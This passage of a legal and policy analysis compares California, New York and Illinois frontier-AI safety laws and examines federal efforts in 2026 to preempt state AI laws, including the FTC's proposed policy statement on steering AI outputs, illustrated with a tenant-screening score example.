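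New York kept its 72-hour reporting deadline. The law firm Wiley, in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), listed this among the provisions that were "a marked departure" from California's law and described the result as another unique state standard. That seems a little strong, given that one early report can satisfy both states. The more important difference may be the new office inside New York's Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. California's Department of Technology must recommend any updates to that state's definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, and any resulting change would not automatically apply in the other two states.

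Large frontier developers must also register with New York's office, name their main owners and pay a share of the office's costs. Those that fail to file can be fined $1,000 a day. The office was still small that autumn. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported its first full-time appointment on September 21. By mid-November the office had opened registration, and Attorney General Letitia James had announced a unit to enforce the act, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

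### Audits, whistleblowers and penalties

Illinois adopted the independent audit requirement that New York had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026, making Illinois the first state to require such audits of frontier developers (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026). From January 1, 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an outside auditor every year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make the auditor's payment depend on the result.

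The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on frameworks and reports. Those rules require a developer to follow its own framework, so the auditor will have to check whether the developer carried out the tests and precautions it promised. The auditor does not have to decide whether a model is safe. It can see unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

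California relies more on employees to report problems. SB 53 protects staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Employees can sue over retaliation. If an employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

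Illinois also protects whistleblowers, and the bill its Senate passed copied much of California's language, including the anonymous channel. New York's act has no whistleblower section, but it does not change employees' rights under other laws.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective date | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
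| Ordinary incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year from 2028 |
| Whistleblower rules in the act | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

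A $1 million penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue, even for a company that only just meets the $500 million revenue test. Fines this size are unlikely to worry the biggest developers much, though a public lawsuit accusing a company of breaking its own safety promises might worry them more.

Dunne (2026), writing for George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, argues that the three laws appear to be intentionally coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois the audit. The borrowing between the laws was certainly deliberate, but a planned division of labor is harder to see, because California's law included incident reporting from the start and New York's earlier version included an audit.

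### Following a federal standard instead

All three laws have interoperability provisions, which let a developer meet some state duties by following a federal standard. The state first has to designate the standard, which can be a federal law, regulation or guidance document. The developer then tells the state that it will follow the standard, and the state treats it as complying with the corresponding duties for as long as it does so. If the developer fails to meet the standard, it violates state law, so voluntary federal guidance could become binding on a developer that chose this option.

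State officials decide which federal standards qualify. In California and New York, a standard's incident reporting rules must be "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, and the standard must be meant to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The standard need not require developers to report to the state, but a New York developer using this option must send the state copies of its federal reports. Both states limit the option to incident reporting, so a developer would still have to publish its framework and model reports under state law.

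Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that in Illinois the option can cover more of the act, including frameworks and audits. But the conditions are also harder to meet, because a federal standard must require independent audits as well as incident reports. A standard that covered only incident reporting could qualify in California and New York but not in Illinois. The House draft of June 2026 included both audits and incident reports, according to the Institute for Law & AI, but Congress had not passed it.

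No federal standard was known to have qualified, so the option was still theoretical for developers. When Morrison Foerster described the provisions on September 1, 2026, it treated designation as a future step and named no standard that any state had accepted.

Morrison Foerster also suggested that these provisions make courts less likely to find that a future federal law impliedly preempts the state laws. This is plausible where a state accepts the federal standard, because a developer could then obey both governments by following one set of rules. The provisions would not help if Congress expressly barred the state laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

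### What developers published

Large developers were publishing safety frameworks before any state required them. The California legislature found in SB 53 that major developers had voluntarily made such frameworks an industry best practice, but that not all developers gave consistent and sufficient information. A framework on a company's website in 2026 is therefore weak evidence that the law changed the company's behavior. SB 53 clearly changed the framework's legal status, because a large developer that departed from its framework could now face a penalty.

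Only California's requirement had taken effect in 2026, so no developer needed a single framework that satisfied several of these states. The legal obstacles to using one are small, since none of the three laws requires a separate document for its state. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also describes an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks that extends to bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

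OpenAI went further. On June 2, 2026, it proposed that Congress write recent and pending state laws, including these three, into federal law and then preempt the states, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026). OpenAI seems to have objected less to the rules themselves than to having several states in charge of them. The proposal did not change the company's duties in California.

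Using one framework in all three states would save work, but breaking one commitment in it could violate three laws. From 2028, a large developer that ignored a safeguard in its framework could face a first penalty of up to $1 million in each state, and each state's attorney general could decide whether to sue.

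## What did the federal government do against state AI laws, and did it change anyone's duties?

No federal agency action under Executive Order 14365 in its first year released a company, by itself, from a state AI law. The Justice Department set up its AI Litigation Task Force on time, and the White House sent Congress a short legislative proposal. But the Commerce Department missed its deadlines for a list of objectionable state laws, which other parts of the order depended on, and for a notice on broadband grants. Congress debated several AI bills but passed none that overrode state laws.

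Companies could not use the order as a defense either. Under the last section of the Federal Register text, it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. If Colorado's attorney general sued a landlord for failing to send the required notices, the landlord could not answer that the president considered the law too burdensome.

### What the order required and what agencies delivered

| Instruction | Due | Latest known position | What could change a company's duties |
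|---|---|---|---|
| Create the AI Litigation Task Force | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9 | A court order blocking a state law |
| List "onerous" state AI laws | March 11, 2026 | Unpublished on June 22; no later publication known | Nothing in the list itself |
| Set conditions on leftover broadband money | March 11, 2026 | Still missing on September 30 | A state changing its law to keep the money |
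| Review other federal grants | No deadline | No published result known | A state changing its law or agreeing not to enforce it |
| Open a Federal Communications Commission proceeding on an AI disclosure standard | 90 days after the list | Not yet due in late June | A valid federal rule |
| Issue a Federal Trade Commission policy statement | March 11, 2026 | Missed the deadline | A court accepting its reasoning |
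| Propose a federal law | No deadline | Published March 20, 2026 | An act of Congress |

The Task Force was the only item agencies delivered by a fixed deadline. The Justice Department created it in a January 9 memo, according to S&P Global Market Intelligence. It can sue states, but it cannot order a state attorney general to drop a case or promise a company immunity from such a case.

Many lawyers expected the Task Force to wait for the Commerce Department. *March 2026 Federal Deadlines That Will Reshape the AI Regulatory Landscape*, by the law firm Baker Botts, said Commerce would first identify state laws and then refer them to the Task Force. The order doesn't require this. It lets the Task Force challenge any state AI law that conflicts with federal policy, whether or not Commerce has listed it. In April, the Justice Department went to court over Colorado's law although Commerce had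 not published a list.

### The missing Commerce list

The list had to identify state laws that conflicted with the order's policy of a "minimally burdensome" national framework. It had to include at least those laws that required AI models to "alter their truthful outputs" and those that might force companies to disclose information in violation of the Constitution.

Politicians and companies had strong views about what should be on it. In February, two Republican members of Congress wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to complain about Colorado's 2024 law and New York's RAISE Act (Office of Rep. Gabe Evans, *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter*, 2026). California's SB 53 was a less certain target. A leaked draft of the order had criticized it by name, but the signed version named only Colorado's law. Bullock took the change to mean that federal action against SB 53 had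 gone from "virtually certain" to "merely probable".

Sources disagree on whether the Commerce Department published its list of state AI laws. According to AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, the department published it on March 11, the day it was due, with Colorado's law and SB 53 on it. But on April 24, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that the department had neither completed nor publicly announced it. On June 22, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a group that favors limits on regulation, wrote that Commerce had "yet to publish" it. Manatt Health also found no published list at mid-year.

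The wiki is almost certainly wrong. No known Commerce Department document supports its account, and the broadband notice that depended on the list did not appear in March either. Law firms had been predicting the publication date and likely targets since December, so the page may present a forecast as fact. According to the latest direct report found, from June, the list was still unpublished.

A developer that stopped updating its safety framework because it mistakenly believed SB 53 was on a federal list would still have been violating California law. That would have been true even if the list were real, because listing a law could expose the state to a lawsuit or a loss of grants but would not suspend the law.

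### Broadband money and other grants

Bullock thought the order's funding provisions had the most potential to affect state AI legislation. They put pressure on states rather than companies, and poorer rural states would feel it most. California and New York could more easily afford to lose the money and keep their laws.

The main fund at stake was the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD) program, which Congress created in 2021 with $42.45 billion to extend high-speed internet service. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, runs it. After the Trump administration told states to favor cheaper projects, about $21 billion was left over. The original rules allowed states to spend leftover money on related purposes such as telehealth, job training and digital literacy, according to StateScoop's *NTIA shares long-awaited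 update on use of leftover BEAD funds*.

The order directed the department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for this "non-deployment" money, as far as federal law allowed. It did not direct the department to withhold money for building networks.

NTIA kept postponing the decision. On March 6, its head, Arielle Roth, said the agency needed more time to review comments (Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding*, 2026). On June 30, she promised Congress guidance "this summer" (Roll Call's *Billions in rural broadband funds still on hold*, 2026). NTIA issued a notice on September 3, but it only opened another round of funding for homes and businesses that earlier rounds had missed. The agency left other uses of the money to "subsequent guidance" (Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants*, 2026).

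The next day the agency said guidance would not come right away (Neenan, 2026, *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says*). On September 30, six senators, including two Republicans, were still asking for it (Keith, 2026, *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*). States therefore could not plan how to spend the non-deployment money, whether or not they had regulated AI.

The new round may also weaken the threat by using up some of the money. An institute at New York Law School gave StateScoop an early estimate that the round would cost $5.6 billion to $9.3 billion. If that is right, the roughly $12 billion to $15 billion left for other uses would still be enough to matter to a state budget.

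It is uncertain whether NTIA could legally withhold the money. House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats (2026) argued in a March letter that the agency could not limit how states used it, because Congress had deliberately given them flexibility. States could also cite a similar case, in which a federal court in Rhode Island ruled in November 2025 that the Transportation Department could not lawfully require grant recipients to help enforce immigration law. The court found that the requirement exceeded the department's authority, was arbitrary, and violated the constitutional limits on federal spending conditions.

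The BEAD statute makes such a case harder to win. It exempts NTIA's decisions from the general law against arbitrary agency action, and in lawsuits brought under the statute, courts may overturn them only for corruption, fraud or misconduct. States would probably have to argue that NTIA had acted outside the statute altogether. Bullock thought they had a decent chance, but noted that even the prospect of a years-long delay might discourage some legislatures.

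The order also directed every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, which are those where the agency has some choice over who gets the money. According to Bullock, these make up more than a quarter of the roughly $1 trillion in federal grants that state and local governments receive each year. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warned that billions of dollars could be at risk. Much of that money probably isn't, because an agency still needs authority from Congress to attach a condition about AI.

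As a condition of a grant, an agency could ask a state to sign a binding agreement not to enforce its AI law during the grant period. This would come closer to affecting companies than anything else in the order. If California signed such an agreement covering SB 53, its attorney general would not enforce the law for perhaps two years, but the law would remain in force, and a company that treated the agreement as a repeal would be taking a considerable risk. A developer's safety staff could still sue if the company punished them for reporting a danger. Depending on the agreement, the state might also be able to seek penalties later for violations during those two years.

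Informal pressure may have had more effect. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican-led states to change AI bills it disliked. If legislatures weakened or dropped bills in response, that may have saved companies some compliance work that a count of enacted laws would not show. The pressure did not stop state regulation in general, since states had enacted 109 new laws by July.

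### The Federal Communications Commission's part

The order asked the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone, broadcasting and internet networks, to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models. The standard would preempt conflicting state laws, and the likely targets were California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The FCC's 90 days would begin only when Commerce published its list, so the agency had no deadline without one.

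Opening an FCC proceeding would not have changed anyone's duties unless the FCC then adopted a rule and the rule survived in court. The Communications Act gives the FCC authority over telecommunications services, and an AI model is not one, even if people reach it over the internet.

The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, had said the agency was looking into whether the act went further, but few experts thought it did. Bullock cites a detailed study by Lawrence Spiwak, who supports preempting state AI laws but concluded that the FCC was "highly unlikely" to succeed. Recent Supreme Court decisions make the attempt even harder, because courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute and expect clear authorization from Congress when an agency claims power over a major question.

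*New Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025) reports that nearly two dozen state attorneys general, two of them Republicans, warned the FCC on December 17, 2025 that courts would strike down any such ruling. A voluntary federal standard might have been more useful to frontier developers, because the three frontier laws let them follow a state-approved federal standard in place of some state duties.

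### The interstate commerce argument

The order suggested several legal grounds for challenging state laws. The one that drew the most attention was the dormant commerce clause. The Constitution gives Congress power over trade among the states, and courts have long inferred that this also limits what states can do when Congress has not acted. The Center for American Progress traces the order's version of the argument to the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which published it in September 2025.

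The main obstacle to challenging state AI laws under the dormant commerce clause is the Supreme Court's decision in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of pigs kept in very small pens. Almost all the pork sold in California came from other states, so farmers elsewhere had to rebuild their barns or lose a large market. The Court let the law stand because the clause mainly stops states from favoring their own businesses over outsiders, and California's law treated all pork alike. The Court also refused to treat a state law as almost automatically invalid just because it affects how companies operate elsewhere.

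State AI laws generally apply to in-state and out-of-state companies alike. New York's 72-hour reporting rule, for example, is the same for a developer in Manhattan as for one in San Francisco. A law that exempted New York developers would be much more vulnerable to a legal challenge.

Critics of state AI laws therefore rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), in which the Court struck down Arizona's requirement that a grower pack its cantaloupes inside the state. Under *Pike*, even a law that treats everyone equally can fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. This argument still had some chance after *Ross*. The justices disagreed about how to apply the test, but Justice Brett Kavanaugh counted six of the nine as keeping it.

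The argument still seems unlikely to defeat the best-known AI laws. Andreessen Horowitz argued that proposals such as the RAISE Act were unlikely to make people much safer, so their benefits could not justify their costs. Bullock answered that this is a policy judgment, which *Ross* leaves largely to legislatures. In *Pike*, the Court distinguished Arizona's rule, which protected the reputation of local growers, from safety laws. The final RAISE Act's costs are also modest for the developers with the heaviest duties, since each has more than $500 million in revenue and most of the paperwork overlaps with California's.

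A company would have a better case if two states imposed incompatible requirements. In 1959, the Supreme Court struck down an Illinois law that required trucks to have curved mudguards, partly because Arkansas required straight ones and trucks would have had to change mudguards at the border. But the Court has mostly applied this reasoning to transport, and the main state AI laws don't conflict in this way, because a company can comply with all of them at once.

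### The compelled speech argument

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. Many state AI laws require companies to publish or report something, so a First Amendment argument could apply to more of them than the commerce clause argument. The order referred to the First Amendment argument by asking the Commerce Department to look for unconstitutional disclosure requirements.

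Under *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a state can usually require a business to give customers factual and uncontroversial information about its services, if the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts are much more suspicious of laws that make a company express an opinion. In 2024, a federal appeals court blocked part of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The court saw the reporting requirement as forcing companies to take positions on contested questions.

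Colorado's notice to rejected applicants seems fairly safe under these decisions, because a landlord that tells an applicant that software contributed to a rejection is stating a fact about its own service. The frontier laws are more open to challenge, because a developer must describe how it decides whether its model could cause a catastrophe, and the size of that danger is disputed. But the developer chooses its own standards, and the state does not tell it what to conclude. A court could reasonably go either way, though a developer that had voluntarily published similar frameworks for years might struggle to show that the requirement did it much harm.

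Even a successful challenge might not help a company much. If a court blocked only the duty to publish a framework, the duty to report safety incidents could remain. The argument also does little against rules that govern what companies do. It would not obviously remove Colorado's requirement to let rejected applicants ask for human review, or Texas's ban on building AI with intent to discriminate.

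### Preemption without a federal AI statute

Even implied preemption must be based on a federal law, and for most state AI laws it is hard to name one. No federal statute prohibits a company from telling a job applicant that it used AI, or from sending California a report about a dangerous model.

When courts decide whether a state law obstructs federal policy, they look for the objectives of Congress. The administration could argue that state AI laws obstruct the national policy of light regulation, but that policy comes from one sentence in an executive order. The administration also cannot rely on the moratorium that Congress rejected in 2025, because a failed bill is not federal law.

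Existing federal laws and regulations cover particular industries, such as banking and medical devices, and some state requirements might conflict with them. Such a conflict could excuse a bank or device maker from a specific state requirement, but it would not remove a whole state AI law for everyone else.

### What Congress considered in 2026

Only Congress could settle preemption of state AI laws for the whole country, and the White House's March proposal gave it little legislative text. Axios described the proposal as a four-page list of priorities. The order had barred the proposal from preempting lawful state rules on child safety, most state rules on AI data centers, and state rules on states' own use of AI.

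The executive order exempts child safety laws only from its legislative proposal. The law firm ZwillGen, in *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), overstated the exemption by applying it to the administration's preemption efforts generally. The order still allows the Task Force to sue over a state's child safety law and agencies to withhold grants because of one. They might well avoid doing so for political reasons, but a chatbot company could not assume that such a law would be challenged or that it would be left alone.

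The most detailed bipartisan attempt came on June 4 from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their draft would have preempted some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have written existing federal AI programs into law (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The draft would have required large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would have barred states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", as quoted in Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*.

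That wording would have helped some companies far more than others. It seems aimed at SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois audit law, so frontier developers would have had one federal regime in place of several state ones, at least for three years. An employer that screens applicants with software does not develop models, so it would probably have kept all its duties under Colorado's law. Courts might have had to decide whether Colorado's rules for companies that build hiring tools target development or use.

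Leading members of both parties criticized the draft, and a safety group complained that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

By September, several AI company leaders were calling for slower development, and members of Congress had become more willing to regulate AI. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, still expected no quick result. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reported that lawmakers had introduced dozens of bills in the House and Senate, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow. Another draft appeared in the Senate that month.

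*September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. On September 29, AI executives signed an accord with Trump on the safety of frontier models. Earlier that month, he had called warnings about AI safety a "hoax." The accord was voluntary and could not replace any state requirement.

Unlike the June draft, House plans in November would keep stronger state laws. Lawyers call this a federal "floor" because every company must meet the national minimum, and states can require more. A floor would help people in states with no AI law, but it would do little for a company that wanted one set of rules. If Congress required incident reports within 15 days, for example, a developer would still have to meet New York's 72-hour deadline.

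The November elections made it less likely that Congress would pass a law that simply overrode state AI rules. Democrats won both chambers and take control in January 2027, though Trump can still veto their bills. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicted more congressional investigations of AI companies and advised the companies to assess their exposure in states that had elected new attorneys general. Until January, the outgoing Congress could still try to attach preemption to a year-end bill, as supporters of preemption tried and failed to do in 2025.

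## Could obeying a state AI law break federal law?

In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, proposed a theory under which a company could break federal law while trying to obey a state AI law. If the company changed its system's answers to satisfy the state without telling customers, the FTC might accuse it of deceiving them. A company could usually avoid the problem by disclosing the change. The FTC apparently had not adopted the proposal by early December.

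Executive Order 14365 directed the FTC to explain when federal law preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The explanation was due in March. On July 1, the FTC (2026) announced a proposed policy statement, which its commissioners had voted 2–0 to release for public comment. The commissioners singled out Colorado's AI law, which they said "appears to coerce" companies into altering their models' output to serve the state's ideological aims.

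### The test for deception

The proposal relies on Section 5, the part of the Federal Trade Commission Act that bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The FTC has used the same test for deception since 1983. ICLE, a law and economics research center that commented on the proposal, sets out its three parts:

1. A company says something, leaves something out or does something that is likely to mislead.
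2. It would mislead a consumer who was acting reasonably in the circumstances.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer buys or does.

A shop that sells an ordinary watch as waterproof meets all three parts. The claim can also be implied or a half-truth, and misleading even a small share of consumers can be enough, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *FTC Proposes New Policy on AI Accuracy* (2026). The FTC must weigh harm against benefits to call a practice unfair, but not to call it deceptive. It took no position on whether steering an AI system might also be unfair.

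### How the FTC got from accuracy to preemption

The FTC began with what users expect. AI companies market their products as giving the best answer the technology allows, and the FTC treated this marketing as a promise, partly explicit and partly implied. Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* notes that the FTC also cited one AI developer's finding that consumers accept AI output without checking it further more than 90% of the time.

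That figure shows that people trust AI systems, but not that anyone promised them accuracy. ICLE pointed out that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all warn users about errors, and that OpenAI states that accuracy "will never reach 100%". These warnings make it hard to argue that a reasonable user expects perfect answers. They answer the FTC's actual complaint less well, because users can't learn from a warning about mistakes that a company has deliberately aimed the system at something other than accuracy.

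The FTC called this "steering" and gave the example of a company that secretly trains a model to distort its answers to factual questions in order to correct supposed "historical injustices". Users of such a model cannot tell that the company has deliberately made its answers worse. The FTC concluded that steering a system toward a goal users did not ask for and would not expect is probably deceptive, unless the company tells them.

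The FTC then rejected compliance with state law as a defense. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) quotes its view that a company's "motives for deceiving consumers are irrelevant" under Section 5. This is the most conventional part of the argument. The law firm Wiley's *Wiley Consumer Protection Download (October 13, 2026)* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, warned 24 large health care companies that following another federal agency's price transparency rules would not protect them from a deception claim. Given that warning, obeying Colorado's law seems unlikely to protect a company either.

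The FTC acknowledged that its statute does not expressly preempt state law. But it argued that Section 5 would impliedly preempt a state law requiring an AI company to deceive its customers, because such a law "obviously conflicts" with Section 5.

Colorado's law was the main example, but a weak one. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes that even the 2024 version did not expressly require anyone to build ideological bias into a model, and that Colorado had already replaced it with a narrower law. The FTC answered that the revised law raised the same concern because it could still make AI companies liable for discrimination by their customers. That liability might well lead a cautious developer to change its model, but it doesn't require the developer to hide the change.

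### What the proposal left alone

The theory does not cover ordinary errors. If a chatbot invents a court case because of the limits of its technology, the FTC would not treat the mistake itself as deceptive, although it might sue a company that understated how often such mistakes happen. The Massachusetts Attorney General (2026), in a comment for 21 attorneys general, cautioned that the distinction between errors and design choices may not hold. As the technology improves, developers may be able to prevent some of these errors, and a preventable error starts to look like a design choice.

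The FTC also did not object to companies blocking illegal content or stopping their systems from helping with cyberattacks. It accepted that AI systems balance accuracy against brevity, clarity and relevance, and that a user who asks for a short story wants fiction.

Companies could even steer their systems toward goals that users would not expect, as long as they disclosed this clearly and prominently enough to change users' expectations. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) that a line "buried in terms of service" might fail, as might a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further a system departs from what users expect, the more prominent the notice must be.

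### A vendor adjusts a tenant score

Suppose a vendor sells Colorado landlords a score that predicts whether an applicant will fall behind on rent, and advertises it as "the most accurate score available". In testing, the vendor finds that the score rejects Black applicants at twice the rate of white applicants. Part of the gap comes from old eviction cases, including many that landlords later dropped.

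Colorado can put pressure on the vendor and its customers under two laws. Its revised AI law requires notices, explanations and human reviews, and its older anti-discrimination law still applies. States can also act without an AI law. The attorneys general noted that landlords and lenders are responsible for screening software that breaks existing law, and that Massachusetts settled with a student loan company in 2025 over discriminatory AI used to screen applicants.

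The vendor might start by removing the dropped eviction cases. If those cases do little to predict who pays rent, the score becomes fairer and predicts at least as well without them. The FTC would have very little to object to, because the landlord still gets the best prediction the vendor can make. The proposal seems to assume that reducing bias reduces accuracy, and NCLC's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* disputes that assumption on behalf of the consumer group's low-income clients. The attorneys general gave a counterexample from medicine, a genetic risk tool that was less accurate for non-white patients because its training data was racially homogenous. Fixing a problem like that would make the tool more accurate.

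But suppose a gap remains, and the vendor retrains the model to narrow it further. The new model predicts correctly for 78 applicants in 100, down from 80, but the vendor keeps its advertisement and doesn't disclose the change. The FTC would then have a plausible case, because the advertisement is likely to mislead, a reasonable landlord would believe it, and some landlords would have bought a different score had they known. The vendor could face this claim under the ordinary rules on false advertising, with or without a policy statement.

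The proposal would matter more if the vendor had never claimed its score was accurate. The FTC would then have to argue that selling a predictive score implies a promise to predict as well as possible. A court might accept that for a product whose only purpose is prediction, but landlords may equally expect a score they can lawfully use. The attorneys general likewise argued that consumers generally expect products to comply with the law.

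A clear notice would probably satisfy the FTC. The vendor could drop the boast and print two sentences on every score report and in its sales material: "We adjusted this score to reduce unequal rejection rates between groups. It predicts missed rent slightly less accurately than our unadjusted model." A vaguer notice is riskier. Arnold & Porter doubted whether stating that a company's outputs are designed to comply with applicable law, including anti-discrimination law, would be enough, and Steptoe found that the proposal gives little guidance on what a sufficient notice would say.

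The vendor may also have to consider the applicants' expectations. Arnold & Porter reads the proposal as covering the people on whom a company uses an AI system, as well as its customers. The landlord could add the vendor's two sentences to the notice Colorado already requires.

Colorado could still act if the landlord discriminated or failed to send an explanation, whatever the score report said. But the Colorado law doesn't stop the vendor from disclosing the adjustment, so the vendor can meet its state duties without deceiving anyone. The vendor may lose some sales to a competitor with an unadjusted score, and landlords who switch take on more risk of a discrimination claim.

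A notice would not make every adjustment legal. Adding points to the scores of Black applicants might violate civil rights law even if the vendor disclosed it. The Justice Department's separate equal-protection claim against Colorado's law concerned that kind of problem.

### Whether the FTC could preempt a state law this way

The attorneys general argued that the FTC cannot preempt state law through a policy statement, because Congress has not given it that power. Section 5 of the FTC Act has no express preemption clause, unlike the federal law on cigarette labels. The signers included the attorneys general of California, Colorado, Illinois and New York, who enforce most of the state laws that the administration disliked, so companies had little reason to expect them to stop enforcing those laws because of the FTC's opinion.

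ICLE reached much the same conclusion, even though it thinks uniform federal policy may work better than a patchwork of state rules. It knew of no state AI law that made it impossible to also obey Section 5. The FTC had relied on a Supreme Court case about natural gas, where Congress had created a comprehensive federal scheme. Consumer protection has no such scheme, and states have long enforced their own laws alongside the FTC's.

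The FTC could fairly reply to part of this that if Section 5 conflicts with a state law, the Constitution displaces the state law whether or not the FTC can preempt it, and that the agency is only pointing out the conflict in its policy statement. Arnold & Porter suggested the FTC could also argue that laws like Colorado's obstruct the purpose of Section 5 by pushing developers into changes that are difficult to disclose fully.

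Neither reply is convincing for existing laws, because the FTC's own proposal allows steering that a company discloses. If the vendor can adjust its score and tell landlords about it, the state has not required it to deceive anyone. The theory would work against a law that ordered a change and also forbade the company to mention it, but ICLE found no example in the proposal of a real conflict.

Spencer Fane warned that a later FTC with different priorities could use the same argument against state laws that permit practices it dislikes.

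### Free speech and vague terms

Several critics argued that the FTC would violate the First Amendment. EFF (2026), the digital rights group, objected that the FTC would decide which AI outputs are accurate enough, and that requiring disclaimers would make this worse. ICLE compared AI developers to social media companies and search engines. Courts have often treated those companies' choices about what to show people as protected speech. Even false statements usually have some protection outside advertising and fraud.

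The best answer to the First Amendment objection is that the FTC would be regulating what companies say about their products, and the government has long been able to punish misleading advertising. ICLE accepts that the FTC can bring careful cases of this kind. The objection is therefore strongest for a chatbot that answers questions about history or politics, and much weaker for a tenant score advertised with a false claim about its accuracy. The ACLU (2026) similarly distinguished uses of AI that the First Amendment protects from those it doesn't.

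In a footnote that ICLE quotes, the FTC also suggested that a state could not restrict truthful speech merely because someone else might use it in a way that had a disparate impact. The FTC set this free speech argument aside as separate from Section 5.

Critics also complained that the key terms were vague. Arnold & Porter expected companies to object that the FTC had not clearly defined "accuracy", "objectivity" or "ideological objectives", terms that are hard to apply to a general-purpose system that gives different answers to the same question. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) argues that the FTC misunderstood how developers build AI systems and what "accurate" means. EFF feared that the vagueness would let officials pressure companies informally, without having to prove a case.

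The FTC could reply that deception cases always depend on the facts and that a company controls its own claims. That reply works for the tenant score, because the vendor can check its predictions against who paid the rent. But it works poorly when a chatbot is asked whether a war was justified, because there may be no agreed answer that the company could have steered the chatbot away from.

### What law firms told clients to change

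Lawyers mostly advised clients to make their marketing match their systems. Spencer Fane told companies to list the goals their systems prioritize, compare them with what customers have been led to expect, and decide whether any gap needs a prominent notice. It added that companies using AI in their own business should be able to support their claims about accuracy and objectivity. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) recommended a careful review of AI tools and disclosures, but noted that a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance.

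Steptoe put more emphasis on records. It suggested that companies identify competing goals in their governance documents, consider whether complying with state law would change what users expect, and document their decisions about steering. The tenant-score vendor, for example, would record why it retrained the model and how accuracy changed. The FTC could use that record against the vendor if it didn't disclose the change, but without the record the vendor would struggle to write a truthful notice or show Colorado what it had fixed.

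Businesses that build on someone else's model have a harder job. Arnold & Porter warned that a company fine-tuning a leading model for its customers might face enforcement even if it has little control over the underlying system. Such a company would need to ask its supplier what the supplier has adjusted, and may not get a full answer.

Spencer Fane and Steptoe both suggested that disclosure might satisfy both the state and federal governments, and neither firm told clients to stop following state law. Spencer Fane also advised clients to document their choices until a court settled the preemption question.

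### What happened to the proposal

The comment period for the FTC's proposed *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) closed on July 31. A month later, the Federal Register still listed the statement as proposed, with no effective date. Spencer Fane had prepared clients for a final version by the fall, but there is no known report that the FTC had adopted or revised the statement by early December, though a very late change is possible.

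There is also no known case of the FTC using the theory against a company or of a court accepting it. Wiley's list of federal actions for the week of October 2 to 8 covered car prices, martial arts franchises, hospital bills and contact lenses. One week is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the lack of reported cases.

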